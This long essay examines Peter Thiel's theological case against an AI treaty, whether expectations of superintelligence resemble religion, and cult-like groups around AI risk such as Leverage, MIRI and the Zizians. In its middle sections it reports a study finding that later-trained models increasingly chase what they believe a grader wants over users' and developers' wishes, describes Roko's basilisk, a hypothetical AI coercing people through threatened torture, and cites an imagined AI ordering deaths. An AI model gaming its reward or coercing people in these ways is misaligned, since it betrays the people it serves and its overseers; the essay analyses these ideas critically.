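A treaty about one technology leaves a government with nearly all of its powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in many countries, but those countries still set their own taxes, run their own police and let people emigrate. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would need to watch keystrokes only if ordinary computers became powerful enough to build dangerous AI.

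Thiel's argument is stronger against a treaty that no country may leave. A country can withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The right to withdraw protects members from tyranny, but Yudkowsky could hardly allow it, because he thinks a single defector could kill everyone. His treaty would contain at least one rule that no country could escape, and Thiel is right to ask who would check the body that decides whether a country has broken it.

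A single rule that no one can escape is still far from a one-world state. For centuries, any country's navy has been allowed to seize pirates on the high seas, and that has not led to a world government.

Thiel's remarks about trade suggest that people who distrust treaties could reduce the danger by helping to write one on AI. He told Robinson that trade treaties should "always be negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade", because believers don't bother with the details. Skeptics of an AI treaty would probably define the forbidden activity narrowly, set a date for the treaty to expire and make it easy for members to dismiss the inspectors.

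AI could also produce a one-world state without a treaty. A company or government with much better AI than everyone else might take control without frightening people into consenting. This possibility should worry a libertarian at least as much as a treaty does, and Thiel has said that a future in which only large language models mattered would be uncomfortably centralised. But it is a small part of his argument because he doesn't expect AI to become that powerful.

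### Theological replies

Thiel relies heavily on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which Paul warns that sudden destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel treats that phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. Paul does not mention the Antichrist in the verse, and readers usually take him to mean people who wrongly feel secure. On that reading, the warning applies better to someone who says AI is under control than to Yudkowsky, who says it will kill everyone.

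Palaver, the theologian who told Thiel about Schmitt, criticizes Schmitt and is much closer to pacifism. He argues that the katechon restrains violence with violence, so it belongs to the old order of sacrifice and scapegoats that Girard thought the Gospels had exposed. Genealogies of Modernity describes the same tension in Thiel's thought, since he admires Girard but wants a power that can keep order by force. The objection is serious for a follower of Girard, but it would also apply to the airstrikes that Yudkowsky would allow on rogue data centres.

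*When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, a Catholic reply also in First Things, is friendlier to Thiel. It agrees that a world without religion may turn to surveillance and false unanimity, but it stresses the sacraments, which it says once directed violence towards reconciliation. Without them, it argues, people keep looking for scapegoats among political enemies and global institutions. By that standard, when Thiel named three living people as soldiers of the Antichrist, he was doing what Girard warned against.

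Solovyov's tale does not support Thiel's use of it very well either. In the story, the Antichrist wins over most Christians by giving each church what it has always wanted. A small remnant holds out, and when its elder asks the Antichrist to confess his faith in Christ, he cannot answer and is unmasked. A test for a false saviour would not help anyone judge whether an AI treaty was a good idea. Lichtenberg also observes that Solovyov distrusted people who bent religion to political purposes.

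### The charge of self-interest

Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and strict surveillance rules could hurt its business. He also invests in AI, and self-interest is enough to explain the complaints about tax treaties in his lectures. Lichtenberg's charge fits the facts, but it is hard to test because a libertarian with no money would probably oppose the same regulations.

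The dates suggest that Thiel is not only protecting his AI investments. He was writing about the Antichrist and the promise of "peace and security" in 2007, when he was giving money to an institute that warned about AI and no important government was planning to restrict it. Calling the dangers imaginary, as Marc Andreessen did, would have served his investments better. Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost twenty-five years, defends him as a serious thinker in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, but he also co-founded Palantir with Thiel and is not a neutral witness. Even Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. He also objects that the language ends the discussion, because nobody can bargain over the details of a regulation with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

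Thiel's company Palantir is the most awkward fact to explain, whether his theory is sincere or self-serving. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology, and a state that wanted to monitor every keystroke would certainly need something like it. Thiel would probably have avoided the subject of surveillance if he had invented the theory just to protect his investments. But if he fully believes it, he has good reason to worry about what his own company sells.

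## Is the expectation of superintelligence a religious belief?

Peter Thiel's warnings about the Antichrist draw on Christianity, but most people who expect superintelligence have no religion. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question said they held no religious views. Yet scholars have argued since the 1990s that forecasts about AI repeat much older hopes and fears. Some claim that AI research partly grew out of Christianity, while others claim only that the forecasts resemble Christian prophecies.

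### What the scholars studied

The historian David Noble made the boldest claim, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He meant the title "literally and historically", as Scialabba quotes him in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, because he thought Western technology and religion had developed together and never separated. Noble began with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that practising the useful arts could restore the likeness to God that people had lost with Adam. He followed the idea through the monasteries, with their watermills and clocks, to Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton, and then to modern work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

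Some of Noble's evidence in *The Religion of Technology* is striking. Stalder's review recounts that the astronaut Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon. Three pioneers of computing, including Marvin Minsky, believed they descended from the rabbi of Prague who in legend brought a clay man to life. In his chapter on AI, Noble argued that researchers from George Boole to Hans Moravec had often wanted a disembodied intelligence as a step towards personal immortality, according to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*.

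But America sent Aldrin to the moon mainly to beat the Soviet Union. Stalder found the chapter on nuclear weapons the weakest for a similar reason, since the Second World War explains the bomb without theology. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that Noble had the causes backwards, and that people wanted better tools anyway and justified them in Christian terms because they lived in a Christian society. What inventors wrote about their motives fits either explanation. Even if Noble is right about where the ideas came from, their origins don't tell us whether they are true, just as Newton's laws predict the orbits of the planets even though he saw himself as a prophet.

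Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison between popular books by Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three features of the ancient texts: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so they can live there. In the modern books, the alienation comes from having slow brains that die, the new world is made of computation, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends for good. Moravec expected robots to bring an earthly paradise before a "Mind Fire" of computation replaced biological life and spread through the universe.

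The parallel with religious belief is close, but Geraci drew it from two of the most exuberant writers on superintelligence. Most of it does not apply to an author who expects a careless laboratory to build an AI that kills everyone.

The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, where about sixty people, mostly young men, discussed how to abolish suffering. She also read discussions on LessWrong without taking part. She found hope at the conference and despair on the website, and thought anxiety about the present lay behind both. When she told a group at the conference that their search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. Singler still thought they were drawing on religious language, perhaps unconsciously. Outsiders sometimes notice what members miss, but it is hard to see how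 the members could have refuted a claim about their unconscious.

Some insiders accept part of the comparison with religion. Hughes (2012), a transhumanist himself, wrote his movement's history as part of the history of millennial thought. He also suggested that people have imagined radically better lives for as long as they have been capable of abstract thought. If so, Christians and transhumanists may resemble each other because neither group wants to die, whether or not one learned from the other.

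### "The rapture of the nerds"

Many evangelical Christians believe in the rapture, when Jesus will take living believers up to heaven. The best-known joke about the singularity calls it "the Rapture for nerds". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the joke to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and Shalizi quotes it in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod probably didn't invent it. The novelist Charles Stross, who wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Cory Doctorow, said in an online discussion that MacLeod had picked the phrase up somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*).

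The nerds do get their rapture in MacLeod's novel, though people often use the joke to dismiss the singularity as a fantasy. MacLeod objected to the nerds' politics and to what they became. Robin Hanson recommended the book to the Extropians in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (Hanson, 2000) and noted that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought that uploading everyone to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool".

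Some believers object to the comparison with religion. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* replies that heart transplants are not miracles either, just science. But surgeons have performed many thousands of heart transplants, while nobody has yet uploaded a mind.

### Cohn's five features

Almost any serious movement resembles a religion in some way, so a fair comparison needs a test devised for another purpose. The historian Norman Cohn provided one in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of medieval Europeans who followed prophets and expected a perfect world. Cohn called movements "millenarian" if they expected salvation to be collective (enjoyed by the faithful as a group), earthly (happening here and not in heaven), imminent (coming soon and suddenly), total (transforming life into perfection, not just improving it), and miraculous (brought about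 by supernatural powers).

| | Kurzweil's singularity | Yudkowsky's extinction | Thiel's Christianity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Partly: unbelievers share in it | No: believers die too | Unclear: he writes much more about the danger than about salvation |
| Earthly | Yes, though it later spreads into space | Happens on earth, but saves nobody | No: the earthly kingdom he describes is the Antichrist's |
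| Imminent | Soon, but after steady growth | Possibly soon and sudden | Possibly this century, but he hopes to delay it |
| Total | Yes | Yes, as destruction | Yes |
| Miraculous | No | No | Yes |

Kurzweil fits the test best. He expects intelligence to "saturate" the universe once people have merged with their machines. He thinks ordinary engineering will bring this about, but he describes the result as humanity's destiny. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that when a film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". Milder optimists fail the test more clearly. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) includes people who think technology will improve life without making it eternal, and that change is too modest to be total.

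Eliezer Yudkowsky fits Cohn's pattern badly, because he expects no salvation. In his forecast, the few people who saw the danger die with everyone else. He also wants governments to postpone the arrival of superintelligence for decades, whereas Cohn's prophets were eager for the events they predicted. He fit the pattern better when he was younger and trusted a superhuman mind to do what was right. He still thinks a safe superintelligence could do enormous good, but he doesn't expect to see that happen.

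Thiel is the only literal believer of the three and the least millenarian. His interest in the katechon, a power that holds back the Antichrist, sets him apart from Cohn's prophets. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) note in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* that such a power also holds back the return of Christ, who comes to defeat the Antichrist. A Christian who wants the katechon to succeed therefore wants the end delayed.

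Cohn might still have seen AI forecasts as millenarian, even though they don't involve miracles. "Norman Cohn," in the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, explains that he found the same fantasies under the "pseudo-scientific veneer" of Nazism and Soviet communism. But he was most alarmed by those movements' urge to purify the world by killing people they imagined as agents of corruption, and nothing like that appears in Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Many of their readers are also well-paid programmers, unlike the poor and displaced people who followed the prophets Cohn studied.

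Scholars have criticised Cohn too. Reviewers disliked his psychoanalytic explanations, which he eventually gave up, and Baghos argues in *Nuancing the 'Millennium' in the Writings of Norman Cohn* that Cohn misrepresented some ancient apocalyptic expectations. These criticisms affect his explanation of why people held their beliefs more than his list of the beliefs.

### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that critics have treated ever since as proof of the site's hidden religion. A basilisk is a mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it, and people later gave the argument that name because it threatens only those who know about it. It runs as follows:

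1. A superintelligence that wanted to help humanity could save more lives the earlier it existed.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have worked hard to build it. It couldn't reach back in time, but people in the past might predict what it would do.
3. If they predicted that it would punish those who knew about it and didn't help, some of them would help.
4. To make that prediction correct, the AI would have to carry out the punishment. If the people had died, it could torture detailed simulations of them.

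The third and fourth steps depend on Yudkowsky's work in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He had argued that two agents who can predict each other's reasoning may be able to cooperate without communicating. Roko extended this to threats and to agents who live at different times.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. He wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", in a comment that Singler (2016) quotes in *dont read this post*. He rejected the argument because, once the AI exists, punishing anyone would be pointless, since it couldn't change the past, and a friendly AI would not want to do it. He also argued that the threat works only on people who can predict a future machine's decisions in detail, which nobody can do. But he worried that someone might find a version that worked.

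In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler compared Roko's argument with the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* explains that in Pascal's wager, believers gain heaven and unbelievers suffer hell if God exists, and neither loses much if God doesn't. Pascal thought it prudent to believe because an infinite punishment outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the punishment is. Roko's argument has the same structure, with a donation or a career in place of faith.

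The basilisk argument also has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. Pascal's reasoning supports obeying any god who threatens hell, including one who punishes Christians. LessWrong readers likewise imagined a rival AI that tortures everyone who helped the basilisk, and two opposing infinite threats give no reason to obey either. The basilisk argument is the weaker of the two because the basilisk will never exist if enough people refuse to build it, whereas people's decisions don't affect whether Pascal's God exists.

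LessWrong's 2016 survey is the best evidence of how many people took Roko's argument seriously. About 5 percent of those who gave an opinion thought the argument was correct. Another 23 percent accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. About 9 percent said they had felt anxious about it, another 12 percent said they had but worried about everything, and nearly four in five had felt no anxiety. The anxious respondents outnumbered the handful that the LessWrong contributor Gwern had suggested, and people who were badly upset by the argument may have left before the survey.

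Some critics suspected that the basilisk was a way to frighten people into giving money to MIRI, much as the medieval Church sold indulgences. Deleting the post and banning all discussion of it would have been an odd way to raise money, although the ban made the argument famous. According to MIRI's Rob Bensinger, Roko had meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

### People who do worship AI

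The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats both Roko and a church called Way of the Future as "literal" examples of religious belief. The description suits the church much better. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded it in 2015 to promote the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. It had official papers but no building or regular services. Levandowski closed it in 2020, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023. Terasem, a movement co-founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, also calls itself a religion and teaches that "God is technological". Both groups are far smaller than MIRI or effective altruism, and neither has had much influence on AI policy.

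Roko proposed no rites and asked nobody to love the machine. He later wished he had never come across the ideas.

A larger religion could still appear once the machines exist. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) compares the traditional attributes of God with those of a superintelligence, matching omnipotence to vast computing power and omniscience to access to nearly all recorded information. Uyar worries that people would come to believe such a machine is infallible. In one of his examples, an AI that has already prevented several wars names a hundred people who must die for the good of future generations, and nobody questions it. The fear that people would obey without question is reasonable, and Yudkowsky would share it. But people who think a superintelligence is likely to kill everyone probably wouldn't treat its word as holy.

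### What a resemblance can prove

In November 2026 the essayist Sam Kahn revived the charge in its strongest form. *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) starts from Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036". Kahn reads this as a sermon: the millennium is coming, so hand over your money now. Musk sells cars, rockets and AI, which is a good reason to doubt him. But there is also a straightforward economic objection, which would apply equally if he had nothing to sell. Even very rich societies would need some way to decide who gets scarce goods such as houses by the sea.

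Kahn also says that Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on computer simulations "launches a religion". Bostrom did write that beings who ran a simulated world would be like gods to the people inside it, and might reward or punish them. But Kahn overstates Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true, without claiming to know which: nearly all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, nearly all those that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. The paper is also a poor guide to his views on AI, since it doesn't predict when a superintelligence will arrive or what it will do.

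Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, draw a more useful distinction between writers who think a transformation is inevitable and those who think it likely. In 1983 Vernor Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. Kurzweil argues that whenever a technology levels off, a steeper curve follows, and he traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. Bostrom, by contrast, made his forecast conditional on technical progress continuing and superintelligence being possible. Kurzweil's version sounds more religious because it leaves almost no room for events to go differently. Fisher and Severini suspect that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* retains some of the same sense of destiny. They also warn that belief in an inevitable outcome makes companies race to be first, which helps bring it about.

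The AI employees who asked Washington for a way to slow down evidently thought the outcome was still open.

Yudkowsky's main answer to such comparisons is that foolish believers don't make a claim false. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), he argued that people would probably form flying-saucer cults whether or not aliens had visited, so the cults are almost no evidence either way. Scott Alexander argued more broadly in a 2015 blog post, *Is Everything a Religion?*, that close communities tend to have heroes, taboos and texts that everyone has read, so a critic who looks for these things will find them almost anywhere. Scialabba had similarly complained in his review of Noble that people now describe Marxism, vegetarianism and attitudes to the internet as religions.

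An example with made-up numbers illustrates how much the resemblance to religion should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is a mortal danger. If the danger is real, there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that the people warning about it will look like a religious movement, because frightened people gather around leaders and talk about the end of the world. If the danger is imaginary, the chance might be 90 percent. Seeing that the movement does look religious should then lower this person's estimate from 10 percent to about 9. The resemblance would matter more if real dangers seldom attracted such movements, but nuclear weapons and climate change have both attracted them.

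The comparison is more useful as a warning about bias. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay for effective altruists, compares predictions by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that an implicit religious story may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the risk to humanity from AI and underrate the risk from climate change. That possibility is a good reason to recheck Ord's estimates, but showing that they are wrong requires evidence about AI and the climate.

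Religion News Service points out another similarity: both kinds of prophecy are conditional. Believers will survive if they are faithful, and humanity will survive if engineers give AI human values. But doctors also tell patients that they will live if they have an operation. Such claims should be judged by the evidence that the remedy works, and nobody yet has good evidence that giving AI human values would work for a superintelligence.

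### Forecasts that people can check

Some religious predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, but many are not. By December 2026, enough time had passed to judge several of the forecasts about AI and technical progress.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Henry Adams, historian, 1909: progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet, with four years left |
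| Kurzweil, 1999: life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | Wrong: about 79 in the United States |
| Singularity Institute, 2001: its own AI surpasses humans by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16 percent chance that AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did, in July 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in the mid-2040s | Too early to say |

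Adams's prediction is the best argument for caution about extrapolating from trends. Fisher and Severini describe how he noticed that coal output kept doubling, concluded that human thought must accelerate in the same way, and arrived at a date. Kurzweil made the same kind of extrapolation from computer chips.

The Singularity Institute's failed date is also hard to excuse, because the institute was forecasting its own work. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and those by experts looked much like those by amateurs and like earlier ones that had failed. This supports the argument in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) that human-level AI, like the second coming, always seems to lie in the future.

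Armstrong and Sotala did not, however, find that forecasters placed the arrival of human-level AI just before their own deaths, as Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had suggested people do with utopias. Since then, the predicted dates have moved earlier, whereas believers in a failed prophecy push its date back. According to Uyar, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI in the 2040s when asked in 2022, and by about 2030 after GPT-4 came out. He noted that if the estimates had kept shifting at that rate, human-level AI could have arrived as early as 2026.

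Whether superintelligence has arrived depends on the definition. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office, and none did any of them as well as Epoch expects of its employees. A system that can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't do office work to an employer's standard isn't a superintelligence in the sense Bostrom and Yudkowsky use.

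Sceptics' forecasts have also done badly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collected objections to work on AI safety, including the claim that superintelligence was hundreds or even thousands of years away. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci doubted the leap from tools that answer email to godlike machines. AI has since advanced far beyond such tools, though nobody has built a godlike machine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that an uncertain date is a reason to prepare now. That is sensible, but if the expectation of superintelligence is compatible with every date, it needs some other support.

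Yudkowsky's forecast about the Olympiad is a small example of such support. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, gave the same event about an 8 percent chance. Yudkowsky thought it at least twice as likely, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards have trusted his view about twice as much as Christiano's. Neither of them thought it probable, though, and a medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether a machine would kill anyone. In 2002, Kurzweil publicly bet money against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person.

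If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to confirm the prediction, but people can test some of the steps that would lead there. One is that training may give a machine goals its makers never intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. The opposite result was possible, and it would have given Yudkowsky's critics a better argument than any comparison with the Book of Revelation.

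## Have groups around AI risk behaved like cults?

Whether groups around AI risk have behaved like cults is a separate question from whether their forecasts are right. Researchers who study high-control groups look for a leader nobody may question, isolation from outside friends and family, control over members' private lives, and serious consequences for leaving. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton drew up an influential early list of such features in 1961, after interviewing people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. It included control of information, constant confession, and a doctrine that overrides members' own experience.

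Scholars disagree about what "cult" means. Reason's *Cult Country* (2021) describes one definition that includes pyramid schemes, psychotherapy groups and would-be revolutionary parties, and another that requires a living charismatic leader. Under the second, a circle of harmless teenage occultists might be a cult, while Scientology might have stopped being one years ago. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, suspects that people start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four of perhaps five to ten typical traits. Rationalists have one of these traits, strong beliefs that most people around them don't share, but the abolitionists had it too.

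### Leverage Research

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an account of the trauma she suffered there. Geoff Anders had founded the group in 2011, and Peter Thiel helped to fund it. Jessica Taylor, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), quotes Curzi as saying that Leverage "was very good at convincing me that I was wrong". Curzi needed years to trust her own judgement again. She also described an unofficial agreement, which people signed on leaving, not to speak badly of the organisation. By the end, some members feared that colleagues had planted demons in their minds.

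For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, some of them exes and family friends. Brennan describes how Leverage, a psychology project, developed from "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Members charted their own minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving that person and end the relationship.

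When the theory proved incomplete, the researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices, and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Later, many of them took the occult so seriously that it became hard to decide whose turn it was to pick up the groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

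Leverage fits some of the criteria well, since colleagues probed one another's private thoughts for hours and people who left had reason to keep quiet. The criterion of an all-powerful leader fits less well, because Brennan's interviewees insisted there was no single wrongdoer. In the worst research groups, a trainer who broke people down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep because of panic attacks caused by her own sessions. Other groups stayed more or less normal.

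Anders replied on LessWrong that he was deeply sorry and that he thought Curzi's post was basically honest. Leverage then ran its own inquiry and reported in 2022 that mistakes had contributed to some members' bad experiences. An organisation that investigates itself has reasons to be lenient, so these admissions are more credible than reassurances would be. Some people liked Leverage. Olli Payne found the tools at a June 2018 workshop "incredibly useful" and later worked for Paradigm, a sister company. Payne started there in August 2019, after the original organisation had broken up, and so was not yet an employee during the worst period.

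The problems at Leverage have an ordinary explanation. Its members relied on one small organisation for a salary, a social life and something close to therapy, and someone who quarrelled with a colleague could lose all three. Fear of AI had little to do with it, and libertarian politics had even less. The nearest thing to a libertarian project at Leverage, a cryptocurrency called Reserve, came out of one of the healthier groups.

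### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

Taylor's account is more relevant to AI. She turned down a better-paid offer from Google to work as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She enjoyed the work at first, and thinks she did some of her best research in those years. Around the start of 2017, MIRI's leaders came to believe that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than they had thought, and MIRI became secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since even a refusal to answer would reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to connect people whose projects overlapped.

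Taylor doubted that AI was so close, and colleagues tried hard to change her mind. They discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when it would arrive, arguing that a serious public discussion might make it arrive sooner. One person told her that if she disagreed, she must think she was better at reasoning about reasoning than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would have strongly rejected this argument.

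In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She asks whether this is surprising in someone who had spent over a year considering whether a blog post could end the world. The content of the delusion does seem to have come from her surroundings, but that is weaker evidence that they caused the illness, because psychotic people often have delusions about what was already on their minds.

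Taylor claimed that most of what had gone wrong at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Several readers thought the comparison was unfair and complained that she had borrowed the structure of Curzi's account to make her own case look similar. Scott Alexander argued that she had understated the influence of a separate circle around Michael Vassar, who had left MIRI years earlier and become a critic of it. Alexander later withdrew part of what he had written about that circle. Others confirmed details, and the argument ran to hundreds of comments.

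Taylor herself rejects the word "cult". She thinks it makes an unusual group sound far worse than a normal company, when many normal companies also damage their employees' mental health. She also concedes that responsibility is harder to assign here than at Leverage, which had clear members. CFAR ran events that different people attended, and not everyone who fell ill worked for either organisation.

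MIRI meets few of the usual criteria. Nobody describes it as controlling where its researchers lived or whom they saw, and Taylor could leave. The closest match is control of information, which fear of AI directly caused. Secrecy makes sense if a discovery could help someone build a lethal machine, and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have similar rules. But secrecy also stops colleagues from telling a frightened person that the fear is exaggerated. Taylor's account barely mentions libertarianism. It describes an employer whose staff also found their friends and purpose at work, which made it harder to disagree.

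### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group around Ziz LaSota, a computer scientist who blogged about veganism, gender identity and AI. Brennan calls them "vegan anarchist transhumanists". Outsiders gave the group its name. LaSota's lawyers say she "eschews the term Zizian" and denies having formed a cult with her friends, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The group broke away from the circle around CFAR, which it considered corrupt. In 2019 some members, wearing masks, handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event. Staff at the camp called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters.

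Police have since connected the group with six deaths. In February 2026 seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). These are the cases, with the latest stage that news reports give for each:

| Deaths | Who faces charges | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Several postponements by February 2026; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
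| Richard and Rita Zajko, in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, for murder and conspiracy | New charges in June 2026; she had earlier denied any role |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, for the killing | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | Not-guilty plea; still before trial in September 2026 |

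Two of the six dead were therefore members of the group. Another border agent shot Bauckholt, and Lind reportedly shot Borhanian while defending himself.

The most recent charges are in Pennsylvania, where the prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, said he was "very certain" that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). The authorities don't believe she acted alone, according to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, but Rouse admitted that he did not know who had helped her. In an earlier court filing, Zajko suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

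Youngblut could face the death penalty. In July 2026 the defence said there were reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). The defence lawyers had received only limited evidence after 18 months, and feared that officers might delete recordings from their personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). In September the judge said she was unwilling to leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

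LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, and a charge of obstructing the investigation in Pennsylvania. None of these charges accuses her of killing anyone. The Banner reported that a federal judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation after her lawyer questioned whether she was fit for trial. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself in the federal gun case.

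Cathell (2026) describes the group in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* as having "one shared mission", to stop the rise of AI. The choice of victims does not support this. The landlord, retired couple and border agent had nothing to do with building AI, and no AI laboratory was attacked. WHYY mentions AI only as one of several subjects on which members held radical views.

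Brennan thinks the violence came from an odd version of decision theory, in which people should always escalate when someone threatens them, because nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. Always fighting is then better only if it prevents more than 99 of every 100 threats. It might do that against opponents who could read the person's mind and see the policy. Landlords and traffic officers can't, so they keep making threats and the person loses 100 each time.

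Members had argued for this theory for years before anyone died. Brennan points out that Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog. If so, the usual picture of a leader controlling followers through isolation and exhaustion does not explain that killing. But Brennan calls any account of the group speculative because it has no former members who could describe it from the inside. No court has yet tested these explanations.

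WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* reports that the Zizians "shared anarchist beliefs". Like libertarians, they were hostile to the state, but they were not libertarian in the way that Thiel or Vitalik Buterin is. A libertarian would have taken Lind's side, since he owned the land and was trying to evict tenants for unpaid rent. The case is therefore very weak evidence of what happens when people combine libertarianism with fear of AI. It is better evidence of what can happen when young people with little money live together in vehicles, cut off their old friends and have nobody around to tell them that their theory is mad.

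### How insiders explain it

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, several of them harmless, and partly blames Yudkowsky's essays. Brennan reads the essays as implying that an art of better thinking exists, that it can solve a reader's problems, and that those who learn it will help decide humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems. Many of those who ended up in the worst groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to afford a bed in the Bay Area, and some were transgender people whose families had rejected them. They wanted an authority to tell them how to think, and were less able to leave when the one they found turned out to be bad.

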